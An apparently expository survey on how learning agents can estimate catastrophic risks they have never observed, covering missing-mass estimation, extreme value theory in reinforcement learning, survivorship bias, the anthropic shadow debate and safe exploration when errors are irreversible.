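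Even an accurate estimate of the missing mass gives only the probability of encountering something new, which could be harmless, like a marching band, or dangerous, like a collapsed bridge. An agent that expects something new on 3% of trips does not know how many of those trips will be dangerous.

Early theoretical work on the Good-Turing estimator measured error as the difference between the estimate and the true probability, so an estimate of zero when the truth is 0.001 was off by only 0.001. For catastrophes, the ratio of estimate to truth matters more, because the probability is multiplied by an enormous loss. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator can make this ratio approach 1 for every distribution as the sample grows.

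Their proof constructs pairs of distributions that a sample may not distinguish. It starts with outcomes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It then splits each number after the first into two variants, A and B, and gives one a quarter of the number's probability and the other three quarters. At every number, either variant can get the larger share.

Now take two distributions with the same choices before some number k and opposite choices at k. For a sample of the right size, there is a small but fixed chance that the draws include everything up to and including variant A of k, and nothing beyond it. Both distributions can produce this sample. The missing mass is the probability of variant B of k plus that of all later numbers, and the later numbers together are as probable as k. The missing mass is therefore 1.75 times the probability of k if B has the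 larger share and 1.25 times if it has the smaller, a ratio of 7 to 5.

An estimator uses only the sample, so it gives the same estimate in both cases and is far off in at least one. An opponent who knows the estimator can pick the case that defeats it, then do the same for the next number. These choices produce a single distribution on which the estimator keeps failing as the sample repeatedly doubles. Knowing in advance that the distribution belongs to this family would not help.

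The theorem's practical implications are limited. It guarantees only that the relative error will exceed 0.01% with a probability above 0.01%, and Mossel and Ohannessian say that they made no serious attempt to improve these figures. It shows that no method works for every distribution, but a given method may still do well on a given problem. The delivery agent has a more basic difficulty. A run of 500 crash-free trips is likely whether the crash rate is 1/1,000 or 1/10,000. Any estimator that uses only the record must give the same answer in both cases, although the correct answers differ by a factor of ten.

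An agent can learn the probability of unseen outcomes if it knows something about the distribution. The Good-Turing estimator works whenever the expected number of outcomes seen exactly once keeps growing with the sample, as it does for power laws, in which rare outcomes are plentiful. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, and linguists have long used such estimates for word sequences missing from their data. If the probabilities fall by the same unknown factor from each number to the next, the agent only needs to estimate that factor. Neither case applies to the shortcut, because ordinary trips on it provide no information about the crash rate.

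### Extrapolating from moderate losses

Mossel and Ohannessian extend their result to continuous quantities, showing that without assumptions, no method can learn the probability that the next draw will exceed the largest so far. Extreme value theory supplies an assumption. Hydrologists and insurers use the theory to estimate floods and claims larger than any on record, and several groups have built it into risk-averse agents.

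The most common version is called peaks over threshold. The analyst counts losses as positive, picks a fairly high threshold $u$, and keeps only the amounts by which losses exceed it. A theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan shows that for a wide class of distributions, these excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises:

$$P(X - u > y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

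The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess and the shape ξ sets how slowly large excesses become rare. After fitting the two numbers to the excesses in the sample, the analyst can compute the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases, even where the sample has no data:

$$u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1 + \frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right), \qquad s = \frac{P(X>u)}{\alpha}.$$

The formula requires ξ below 1, since otherwise the average is infinite. It also requires a good threshold $u$. If $u$ is too low, the excesses may not follow the curve, and if $u$ is too high, too few remain to fit it.

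Suppose the shortcut's trips did vary, because the agent lost a point for each minute of delay. In 50 of its 500 trips it lost more than 5 points, and the excesses fit a curve with σ = 2 and ξ = 0.2. For α = 0.1%, the ratio $s$ is 100, and the formula gives an average loss of about 26 points. A record of 500 trips contains, on average, only half a trip from the worst 0.1%, so sorting the trips and averaging the worst ones could not have produced a useful figure.

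Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, tested how much this helps an agent that is learning a policy. In their first experiment, the policy was a single number, and the cost of an episode came from a generalised Pareto distribution whose scale was smallest when that number was 0.4. The agent minimised the average cost of the worst 0.2% of episodes. It sampled 2,000 episodes at each step, so the usual estimate used only four of them. The agent that fitted a curve approached 0.4 faster at all three tail shapes tested (ξ of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), with the greatest advantage for the heaviest tail. Davar and colleagues acknowledge that these were ideal conditions, because the costs came from the same family of curves that the method fits.

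Their second experiment did not have this advantage. A bank that had sold a stock option had to choose how much of one kind of risk to hedge, when hedging was expensive. It wanted to limit its average shortfall in the worst 0.1% of cases. A brute-force search with a million simulated price paths for each candidate put the best hedge at about 60%. The agents learned from 1,000 or 10,000 paths at a time. The agent with the fitted curve made markedly smaller errors than the agent that averaged its worst samples, and the gap was wider with 1,000 paths. Neither settled on the best hedge, because both estimates are biased in small samples. When no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the algorithm uses the plain average of the worst samples instead, which would again give 10 on the delivery agent's original record.

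*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somayaji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to larger agents, whose neural networks predict the whole distribution of returns. These networks learn quantiles, the returns below which given fractions of the distribution fall. With $N$ samples, the variance of an estimated quantile at level τ is roughly $\tau(1-\tau)/(N f^2)$, where $f$ is the probability density at that point. Rare losses lie where the density is low, so the estimates there are poor. Somayaji and colleagues replaced the worst 4% of the predicted distribution with a generalised Pareto curve, and proved that this reduces the variance if the curve matches the true tail.

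The tests used simulated robots that ran, hopped or walked, and a robot that navigated towards a goal. At each step, a robot that exceeded a limit on speed or tilt, or entered a hazard zone, had a small probability of receiving a penalty. The table shows the percentage of time that trained agents spent beyond the limit, averaged over five agents, with the range for three existing risk-averse methods.

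| Task | Chance of penalty per step | With fitted tail | Existing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 5% | 2.9% | 16.6–41.3% |
| Hopper (hopping) | 5% | 3.7% | 11.1–56.2% |
| Walker2d (walking) | 5% | 3.0% | 14.8–20.2% |
| Navigation, one large hazard | 5% | 0% | 10.9–18.3% |
| Navigation, several small hazards | 3% | 2.6% | 12.9–22.3% |

The improvement is large and barely lowered the agent's score in the running task, where it earned 1,502 points against 1,522 for the best existing method. In the walking task it earned 173 against 588, so some of its caution there greatly reduced its score.

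Unlike an unsampled catastrophe, these penalties were common enough for an agent to encounter many times in training. An agent that exceeds the limit for 100 steps has a 99.4% chance of receiving at least one penalty, although slides for a 2025 conference presentation of the study label the 5% penalty "extreme rare risk". Training on the robot tasks lasted 100,000 steps, so an agent that spent just 1% of them beyond the limit would have received about 50 penalties. The experiments therefore show that an agent can make much better use of a few dozen bad outcomes, but they do not test how an agent behaves when it has experienced none. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies extreme value theory to agents with explicit safety constraints, and its method also learns from the extreme rewards and costs in its samples.

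### Crashes on a different curve

It is reasonable to treat a catastrophe as a larger version of ordinary losses for floods, because a record flood comes from more of the same rain that causes ordinary ones, and in the hedging problem, where a bigger move in the stock price brings a bigger shortfall. It is not reasonable for a crash on the shortcut, and the curve fitted to delays shows how large the error can be.

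With σ = 2 and ξ = 0.2, the curve gives a crash, which loses 10,010 points, a probability of about one in ten quadrillion, while the true figure is one in a thousand. Matching the true figure with the same σ would require a ξ of about 2, far above the value at which the average loss becomes infinite. The algorithm that Davar and colleagues use rejects any fit with ξ above 0.9, and even at 0.9 the crash would get a probability of less than one in 100,000. If the delays suggested a negative ξ, the crash could get a probability of zero, because a generalised Pareto curve with negative shape stops at an excess of −σ/ξ. With σ = 2 and ξ = −0.2, no loss above 15 points is possible.

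The theorem also does not justify the curve in this case. It applies only to distributions whose largest values, suitably rescaled, settle into one of a few standard forms as the sample grows. The shortcut's worst possible loss is a crash, which has a positive probability and always causes the same loss. The worst trip in a long enough record is therefore always a crash, so the largest values do not settle into any of those forms.

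A designer can sometimes estimate the probability of a catastrophe missing from the record by measuring something that changes continuously as the catastrophe approaches. If crashes happen when the gap to the car ahead shrinks to zero, the agent can record the smallest gap on every trip and extrapolate from the near misses to estimate how likely a crash is. But the designer has to know in advance how crashes happen, and a record of gaps would not help predict a crash caused by a tyre bursting on an empty road.

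### People who learn the odds from samples

People also have to judge rare events from small samples. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, give the example of a vaccine after which about one child in 14,000 has a seizure. Parents can read this figure, while few doctors have seen a case, so the two groups may weigh the risk differently.

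Their experiment gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before making one choice for real money. One problem, which closely resembled the choice between the two roads, offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the description, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who sampled.

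The students who sampled stopped early, after a median of 15 draws across both buttons. Across the six problems, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 students had seen the loss less often than expected. All 12 took the gamble, compared with only 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also counted for more, since the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices and the first half predicted 59%. Hertwig and colleagues concluded that people who learn from experience behave as if they gave rare events too little weight, and called for a separate theory of such choices.

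Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, thought that prospect theory, the standard psychological account of risky choice, was enough to explain the results. The theory holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. It correctly predicted only 27% of the sampling group's choices when given the gambles' true probabilities, but 69% when given the frequencies each student had drawn, slightly better than its 63% for the students who read descriptions. When Fox and Hadar repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the probabilities, the estimates closely followed the sampled frequencies, with a median correlation of 0.97.

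On this account, the students are in the same position as the delivery agent. They tend to give small risks too much weight, much as a tail-weighted objective does, but many of them never drew the rare outcome and so could not give it extra weight. Fox and Hadar calculate that if 100 people each draw eight times from a gamble with a 2.5% chance of a prize, about 82 of them will never see the prize.

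Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, agreed that sampling error was enough to produce the effect, but argued that the effect could also occur without it. They had students draw all 100 balls from each of two boxes, with pen and paper to keep a tally, so that nobody could miss a rare outcome. The rare outcome was a prize of $20 or $40, and neglecting it would make the riskier box less attractive. Of these students, 38% chose the riskier box, compared with 56% of those who read a description.

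In a second experiment, 24 students chose 100 times between losing 3 points for certain and a 15% chance of losing 20, and saw the results of both options every time. Although the two options had the same average loss, the students took the risk in 74% of rounds, as if the larger loss were less likely than it was. Yet when asked during the second half, they estimated the chance of that loss at 27%, well above the observed 16%.

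The order of the losses complicates this result. Ten of the fifteen came in the first 50 rounds, so in the second half losses from the risky option averaged only 2 points a round, and taking it in 80% of those rounds was a good choice. But judging by the overall figure, students also took it in about 68% of the first 50 rounds, when losses averaged 4 points a round.

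## Survivorship bias in records that ended before the catastrophe

The rule of three assumes a log of every trip, including those that ended in a crash. If the delivery agent keeps its log on board and a crash destroys both the vehicle and the log, the surviving logs will contain no crashes, however dangerous the road is.

Selection bias arises when an outcome affects whether it enters the record, and survivorship bias is the kind in which failure or death removes the entries. If every crash destroys its own log, the surviving logs contain no crashes, whether there are 50,000 of them or 50 million. The record of 500 trips on the shortcut had a different problem, because it was too short. More data reduces that sampling error, and a complete log of 50,000 trips would contain about 50 crashes.

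Survivorship bias also undermines Acerbi and Tasche's guarantee that a sample estimate of CVaR converges to the true value, because the surviving entries are drawn from the distribution of returns given that the log survived. For the shortcut, that distribution puts all its probability on 10, so the estimate converges to 10 for every α.

### A fleet of 1,000 robots

Suppose a company sends out 1,000 robots, each with a 2% chance every month of a failure that destroys the machine and its log. After 24 months about 616 remain, since 0.98^24 is 0.616. The surviving logs cover 14,784 robot-months without a failure. From these logs, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/14,784, or 0.02% a month, which is about a hundredth of the true rate.

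A bigger fleet makes the error worse. With 100,000 robots, the survivors would have about 1.48 million clean robot-months, and the bound would be ten thousand times too low. The true failure rate affects only how many logs survive. At a rate of 10% a month, about 80 of the original 1,000 robots would remain, and all their logs would be clean.

To correct the estimate, the engineers need to know how many robots they started with. The 384 lost robots worked for about 4,432 robot-months before they failed, which brings the total to 19,216 robot-months and the monthly failure rate to 384/19,216, or 2.0%. If nobody knows when the lost robots failed, the engineers can still estimate the rate from the number of robots at the start and the number that survived, provided that the rate was constant and that failure explains every loss. The monthly survival rate is then (616/1,000)^(1/24), or 98%, which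 also gives a failure rate of 2%.

### How failures drop out of an agent's data

The statistician Abraham Wald described survivorship bias in 1943 while studying damage to wartime aircraft, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). The planes he could study were the ones that had returned, so their bullet holes showed where a plane could take a hit and keep flying. Databases of investment funds have the same bias because funds that do badly close and drop out. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) cites estimates that this inflates the measured returns of mutual funds by 1–2% a year.

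Robotics engineers often remove failures from their data. Many robots learn by imitating human demonstrations, and *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, reports that most datasets are strongly biased towards successful ones. Engineers leave out failures because a robot that imitates everything will imitate mistakes. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) also warns that adding failures can destabilise training, because they follow a different distribution of actions from successes.

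*Rollout then Recycle* (2026), which tested seven robot policies on 12 tasks, shows how much such filtering can hide. Of 3,118 attempts, 2,288 (73%) failed. The released dataset includes these failures. If it had included only the successful attempts and the 600 human demonstrations, it would have contained 1,324 episodes and no failures.

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) measured this effect in a model that predicts the results of a surgical robot's actions. A version trained only on successes often predicted success where the robot had failed. The bias in its estimated success rates was 0.325, compared with 0.140 for a version also trained on failures. Yet it ranked competing policies almost as well, so a designer who checked only the rankings could have missed the error.

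An agent can learn from failures without imitating them. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), the robot imitates only the successful runs and uses the collisions to lower its estimates of the value of the situations and actions that led to them. A risk-averse agent also needs examples of collisions to lower these estimates.

Time limits can also keep failures out of the record. Suppose a warehouse robot lifts boxes in a way that burns out its motor after about 40 minutes. If each training episode lasts 30 minutes, even a million episodes would contain no burnt-out motor.

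Human takeovers prevent crashes that would otherwise appear in the record. If a safety driver took over on 12 of 500 trips and the log contained no crashes, the software alone might still have crashed on anywhere from 0 to 12 trips, a rate of up to 2.4%. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company narrows this range by simulating what would have happened without the takeover. The simulation starts from the real positions and movements of everyone on the road, which makes it more realistic than an invented scenario, but it covers only the next few seconds and depends on a model of how other people would have reacted.

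### Records that cannot contain their own end

The company could count its lost robots because it outlasted them. An agent with only its own record cannot count fatal events this way, and neither can a species studying the history of its own planet. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that such a history makes deadly events look rarer than they are.

In their basic model, a disaster such as a supervolcanic eruption happens in some past period with probability $p$, and humanity survives it with probability $q$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that people alive today have an eruption in their past is

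$$\Pr(\text{eruption} \mid \text{survival}) = \frac{pq}{1-p+pq}.$$

In their example, the probability of an eruption is $p$ = 0.5 and the probability that people survive one is $q$ = 0.1. Out of 1,000 Earths, eruptions strike 500, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 Earths with people, and geologists find an eruption on 50 of them, or one in 11. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. As $q$ approaches zero, this factor grows without limit, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record is no guide to the probability of a disaster that nobody could survive.

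*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) had already presented the same model and explained it as an asymmetry between past and future. A huge catastrophe could happen tomorrow, but nobody can expect to find traces of one that happened yesterday.

The "anthropic shadow" is the set of past events that observers could not have lived to discover. On this account, it distorts estimates that rely on traces left on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash. Evidence from elsewhere reduces the distortion. For example, astronomers can count supernovae in other galaxies and search directly for asteroids that might hit Earth.

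Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already applied similar reasoning to events that would destroy the whole planet, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. They argue that nearly four billion years of life on Earth do not seem to rule out even the hypothesis that catastrophes typically sterilise a region of space every 10,000 years, because observers would still be in a region that had escaped.

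They therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on Earth's survival. The other planets in the solar system have not turned into black holes, which limits how often that happens. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, because people would see another planet's destruction only at the moment of their own. For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date at which Earth formed. If catastrophes strike at random with an average interval of τ, a region lasts until time $t$ with probability $e^{-t/\tau}$. If habitable planets form at rate $f(t)$, the formation dates that observers find should follow

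$$f_{\text{observed}}(t) \propto f(t)\,e^{-t/\tau}.$$

If τ were short, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which rules out a τ below 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion at 99.9%.

### Survival as evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no such correction is needed. In his Supervolcano case, one person lives in each generation until extinction. Before each generation there is a chance $p$ of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability $q$. Jack, in generation $n$, knows $q$ and learns that life has survived $k$ eruptions. Thomas holds that if $n$ is large, Jack should be confident that $p$ is close to the observed frequency, $k/n$.

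The probability of this history is

$$\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\,q^k.$$

The part that contains $p$ is the probability of $k$ heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The factor $q^k$ is the same for every $p$, so it does not affect which values of $p$ the history supports. Ćirković and colleagues derive an equivalent formula when they extend their model to many periods.

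To see what happens to the factor of 5.5, suppose Jack is in generation 11, $q$ is 0.1 and there has been one eruption. He compares the hypothesis that $p$ is 1/11, the observed frequency, with the hypothesis that it is 1/2, which is 5.5 times as high.

| Probability of | If p = 1/2 | If p = 1/11 | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life surviving 11 generations | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
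| One eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow, in which one eruption in 11 generations favours the higher rate once Jack takes survival for granted. But survival is strong evidence for the lower rate. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower rate, 1/11, by 72 to 1, exactly as one head in 11 tosses of a coin would. Thomas calls using the middle row without the top one base-rate neglect.

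If every eruption is fatal, Jack will find none in the record and should conclude that $p$ is close to zero. His estimate will probably be slightly too low, since $p$ can't be less than zero, but so will the estimate of someone who judges a coin's chance of heads after watching it land tails 1,000 times.

Thomas makes the same criticism of Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation, which takes the existence of observers as given. When he counts the 13.7 billion years that Earth's region of space has survived as evidence, he gets a lower limit on τ of about 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence, which is again the rule of three (13.7 billion divided by 3). The dispute makes little practical difference here, because both methods imply that such catastrophes are extremely rare.

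### How the observer came to be the one asked

The two sides disagree about whether to treat survival as evidence or as background information. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who studies ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet, none of whom has had a fatal heart attack. If the researcher went looking for centenarians, their having reached 100 is not evidence about the diet. If the researcher picked ten young people at random and all ten reached 100, their survival is good evidence that the diet is healthy.

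Suppose an engineer phones one of the robots in the fleet still working after 24 months. It is certain to answer whatever the failure rate, so its answer is not evidence about that rate. Now suppose the engineer chose robot 417 before launch and phones it after 24 months. It answers with probability 62% if the monthly failure rate is 2%, and 8% if the rate is 10%. An answer is therefore evidence for the lower rate, with a likelihood ratio of nearly eight to one.

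Nobody chose Jack from a pool of survivors, but if life had ended, he could not have been asked. To test whether this matters, Thomas introduces Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's history and whose existence does not depend on it. She can treat Earth's survival as evidence in the ordinary way. Jack and Jill know the same facts, except that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". Thomas argues that the value of $p$ does not affect how likely these two facts about identity are, so both should reach the same conclusion.

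This argument assumes that people who know the chance of an event should assign it that probability, even when the event affects how many people will ever exist. Some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world reject this assumption, as Thomas acknowledges. The opposing premise, that observers should take their existence as given from the start, is also controversial. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), which is about quantum physics, accepts that nobody could observe a lifeless world but denies that this explains why life exists.

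The two sides also measure error differently. Ćirković and colleagues start from the true rate and ask what surviving observers will see, which on average is too few disasters, while Thomas starts from what the observers have seen and asks what they should believe. Both calculations can be correct. After 25 years, about two of the 1,000 robots would still be working, and each could apply the rule of three to its 300 clean months and conclude that its monthly risk is below 1%, when it is actually 2%. Every surviving robot would be wrong, but the rule is designed to fail for at most 5% of all the robots launched, and here it fails for about 0.2%.

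### Replies to Thomas

Several readers tested the argument in the discussion of Rose's (2024) forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, which has the same title as the paper. Will Howard objected with a game in which a player repeatedly draws a ball from a jar and dies if it is red. A survivor must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of death. Survivors have never seen a red ball, so they will always judge the jar safe, whatever it contains. Howard concluded that they should ignore their record and keep their original opinion of the jar.

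Howard withdrew the objection after simulating the game, and a small example shows why. Suppose 1,000 players have jars with 20% red balls and another 1,000 have jars with 1%. After ten draws, about 107 of the first group and 904 of the second are alive. A survivor therefore has an 89% chance of holding the safer jar, and the average risk of another draw is about 3%, well below 10%. The 107 would be wrong to draw again, but they cannot tell which group they are in. The result assumes that both kinds of jar were equally common to begin with. If nearly all jars were dangerous, most survivors would be wrong to draw again.

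Lukas Finnveden raised a subtler problem, which depends on how people should reason about being one observer among many. People using the self-sampling assumption reason as if they were a random observer from the world that exists. Those using the self-indication assumption also give more weight to possible worlds with more observers. Jessica Taylor had shown in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* that people can reject the shadow under either assumption. In her example, there is a single inhabited world, where a cold war would cause extinction with probability either 99% or 10%. Survivors should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1 under both assumptions.

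Finnveden found that the self-indication and self-sampling assumptions disagree when there are two inhabited planets. He started with equal confidence in a 50% and a 10% risk of catastrophe on each planet. After survival, confidence in the 50% risk falls to 35.7% under self-indication but only to 38.5% under self-sampling. A commenter, Trammell, traced the gap to the doomsday argument, a separate consequence of self-sampling that favours worlds with fewer people whether or not anyone has survived anything, and Finnveden accepted this explanation.

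They agreed that one version of the shadow would probably survive, in which observers compare themselves only with others at the same stage of their own civilisation's history, so that nobody counts the people who lived before a catastrophe. Neither found an argument in the 2010 paper for such a narrow comparison. More recent work also gives it little support. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) study the related question of how common life is in the universe, and find that the choice of comparison group does not affect their main conclusions as long as the group is large enough.

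Thomas seems to have the stronger argument. A long run without disaster is evidence of a low disaster rate, and an agent reading its own record need not correct for the fact that it would not have been there to record a disaster. The evidence can still be weak, as it was after 500 trips on the shortcut.

### Did someone pick the record because it survived?

A designer can check a record for survivorship bias, without settling the philosophical questions, by asking whether anyone would be reading it if it had ended badly. If the engineer chose the robot before launch, the record would still exist, because the engineer would have noted that the robot didn't respond. Logs downloaded only from robots that came home fail this test, since a lost robot's log would never have been collected.

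Selection can also happen after testing. Suppose a company tests 100 driving policies for 500 simulated trips each and deploys one that never crashed. Even if every policy had a crash rate of 1 in 100 trips, there would be about a 48% chance that at least one had a clean record. The rule of three would put that policy's crash rate below 0.6%, because the rule doesn't account for the other 99 policies. Running the chosen policy for another 500 trips would remove the bias, provided the company reports the result whatever it is.

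### Lost units, cut-off episodes and near misses

For a fleet, the remedy is to count every unit that started, and the same principle applies to episodes that stop early. An episode that ends at 30 minutes without a failure shows that any failure would have come later. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) notes that excluding censored cases can create selection bias. If the engineers left out the 616 surviving robots because their lifetimes were still unknown, they would divide 384 failures by 4,432 robot-months and get 8.7% a month, more than four times the true failure rate. The correct method is to count the time every robot was observed, whether or not it failed.

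This method cannot show what happens after every episode has stopped. A million 30-minute episodes provide a lot of evidence about the first 30 minutes, but none about whether a motor will burn out at minute 40, unless the designer assumes the risk stays constant over time. A few hour-long episodes would be more useful for detecting that failure.

Near misses are useful evidence because survivors can record them. In the Supervolcano case, every eruption in Jack's record is a near miss. With one eruption in 11 generations and a 10% chance of surviving each, he can estimate the risk of a fatal eruption at 0.9/11, or about 8% per generation, without ever having seen a fatal one. But he needs to know how deadly eruptions are, and estimating that from his record would be biased because it contains only eruptions that life survived.

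Suppose he doesn't know, and starts by treating all values of $p$ and $q$ as equally likely, as Ćirković and colleagues do in their extended model. After $n$ generations with $k$ survived eruptions, his estimate of the risk of a fatal eruption in the next generation is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}\times\frac{1}{k+2}.$$

Multiplying the estimated chance of an eruption by the estimated chance that it would be fatal gives 4.2% after ten generations with no eruptions, 5.6% with one and 6.3% with two. Each survived eruption makes eruptions look less deadly but also more common, and the second effect is larger. Under these assumptions, a near miss should always make Jack more worried.

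Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes and so feel safer. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes the abstract of a later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, which found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and made riskier decisions. People who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

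An agent that learns only from returns has this bias built in. If the delivery agent misses a lorry by half a second, the return is still 10, the same as for an uneventful trip. To show the difference, the designer has to record how close each trip came to a crash. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) grades simulated encounters by the shortest time to collision, where zero is a crash, up to 0.5 seconds is a near-crash, up to 1 second is high risk and up to 2 seconds is a minor conflict. On such a scale, several of the 500 trips that all returned 10 might count as near-crashes.

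## How avoiding danger prevents an agent from learning about it

An agent that learns from its own trips also chooses which trips to take, so its caution affects the evidence it gets. It needs evidence to weigh a hazard correctly, but unless someone else supplies that evidence, the agent can get it only by encountering the hazard, which a cautious agent avoids. How the agent behaves in this situation depends on the kind of uncertainty it is averse to.

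### Aversion to chance and aversion to ignorance

An agent that computes conditional value at risk (CVaR) from a tally of its past outcomes is averse only to the risks recorded there. It is not cautious about a crash it has never experienced, so it keeps taking the shortcut until a crash changes its estimate.

An agent that plans with the upper bound from the rule of three is also averse to uncertainty about the crash rate. It values the shortcut at about −50, so it takes the detour. Because every later trip is also on the detour, the shortcut's record will still contain 500 trips ten years later, and the bound on its crash rate will still be 0.6%. For a road with no trips on record, the bound is 100%, so the agent values every new road at −10,000.

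Suppose the city opens a bypass that earns the agent 10 points a trip and never has a crash. The ignorance-averse agent will never find this out. It gives up 5 points on every trip, or 250,000 points over 50,000 trips, which is as much as it would lose in 25 crashes.

### The price of finding out

The agent could learn the crash risk by driving the shortcut many times. About 3,000 trips would give it a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, since the chance of no crash is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. If the company replaces the vehicle after each crash, it should expect three crashes over those trips.

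A rarer hazard takes more trips to find but causes just as many crashes along the way. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the agent would need 300,000 trips for the same 95% chance, and the company should again expect three crashes. An agent that cannot be replaced makes no more trips after its first crash, so its 95% chance of learning about the hazard is also its chance of being destroyed by it.

Proving that the road is safe is no easier. By the rule of three, even an agent without risk aversion would need 6,000 trips without a crash, and at the true crash rate it has only about a 0.25% chance of completing them.

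Only one vehicle in a fleet has to crash for all the others to learn from it, provided its log survives. This helps when the company can tolerate losing one vehicle, but not when the catastrophe would affect the whole fleet, or everyone.

### Heaven or Hell

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the difficulty to what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and it cannot tell in advance which is which.

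Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 at every step and Hell gives 0. An agent that goes left with probability $q$ ends up in Hell with probability $1-q$ if Heaven is on the left and $q$ if Heaven is on the right. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so no strategy can guarantee more than half the available reward in expectation. Learning doesn't help because the first choice is irreversible.

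An option to do nothing doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that can act or abstain at each step. Abstaining gives zero reward and reveals nothing about the reward for acting. In one of their constructions, the agent faces $T$ situations, all at distance $T$ from anything familiar. The reward for acting is either 1 every time or $1 - LT$, where $L$ limits how fast rewards can change with distance.

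With $T$ = 1,000 and $L$ = 1, an agent that never acts misses 1,000 points if acting was good, and an agent that acts even once loses 999 points if acting was bad. The agent can't tell from what it already knows which case it is in, because the two cases are identical in familiar situations. The possible loss is a catastrophe because it grows with the number of steps, although this may make the construction look contrived. If the loss stayed fixed, a long-lived agent could experiment once and make up for it later.

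Some further assumption is therefore necessary. Plaut and colleagues sort existing assumptions into three groups: that every error is recoverable, that the agent has enough prior knowledge to avoid catastrophe, and that the agent can ask for help.

### Agents that must try everything

By far the most common assumption is that every error is recoverable. This holds in an ergodic environment, where an agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Trying everything there takes the agent time but never traps it permanently. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a fatal state, which the agent can enter but not leave, breaks this assumption.

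Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop the assumption and study agents with a guarantee called strong asymptotic optimality. In every computable environment, meaning any whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, the value of the agent's policy must eventually approach the best value attainable from its current position. This does not require the agent to avoid disasters. An agent in an inescapable trap satisfies the guarantee, because no policy would do better from inside the trap.

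Cohen and colleagues prove that for any event, such an agent will, with probability 1, either make the event happen or reach a point after which the event is inaccessible, meaning that the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than a vanishing probability. When the event is the agent's own destruction, this result implies that the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to do anything that might destroy it. They call an advanced agent in the second state incapacitated, because it has lost much of its power to act.

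The proof has two steps:

1. The agent must try every course of action infinitely often, as long as opportunities keep arising. Suppose it tried some course only 50 times and then never again. There is a computable environment that matches the true one exactly until the 51st try and then pays the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes the 51st try, so it can't tell the two environments apart. In the second one it would miss the maximum reward forever, which contradicts the guarantee.
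2. If some course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which shrinks to zero. With ε = 1%, it is about 0.004% after 1,000 tries.

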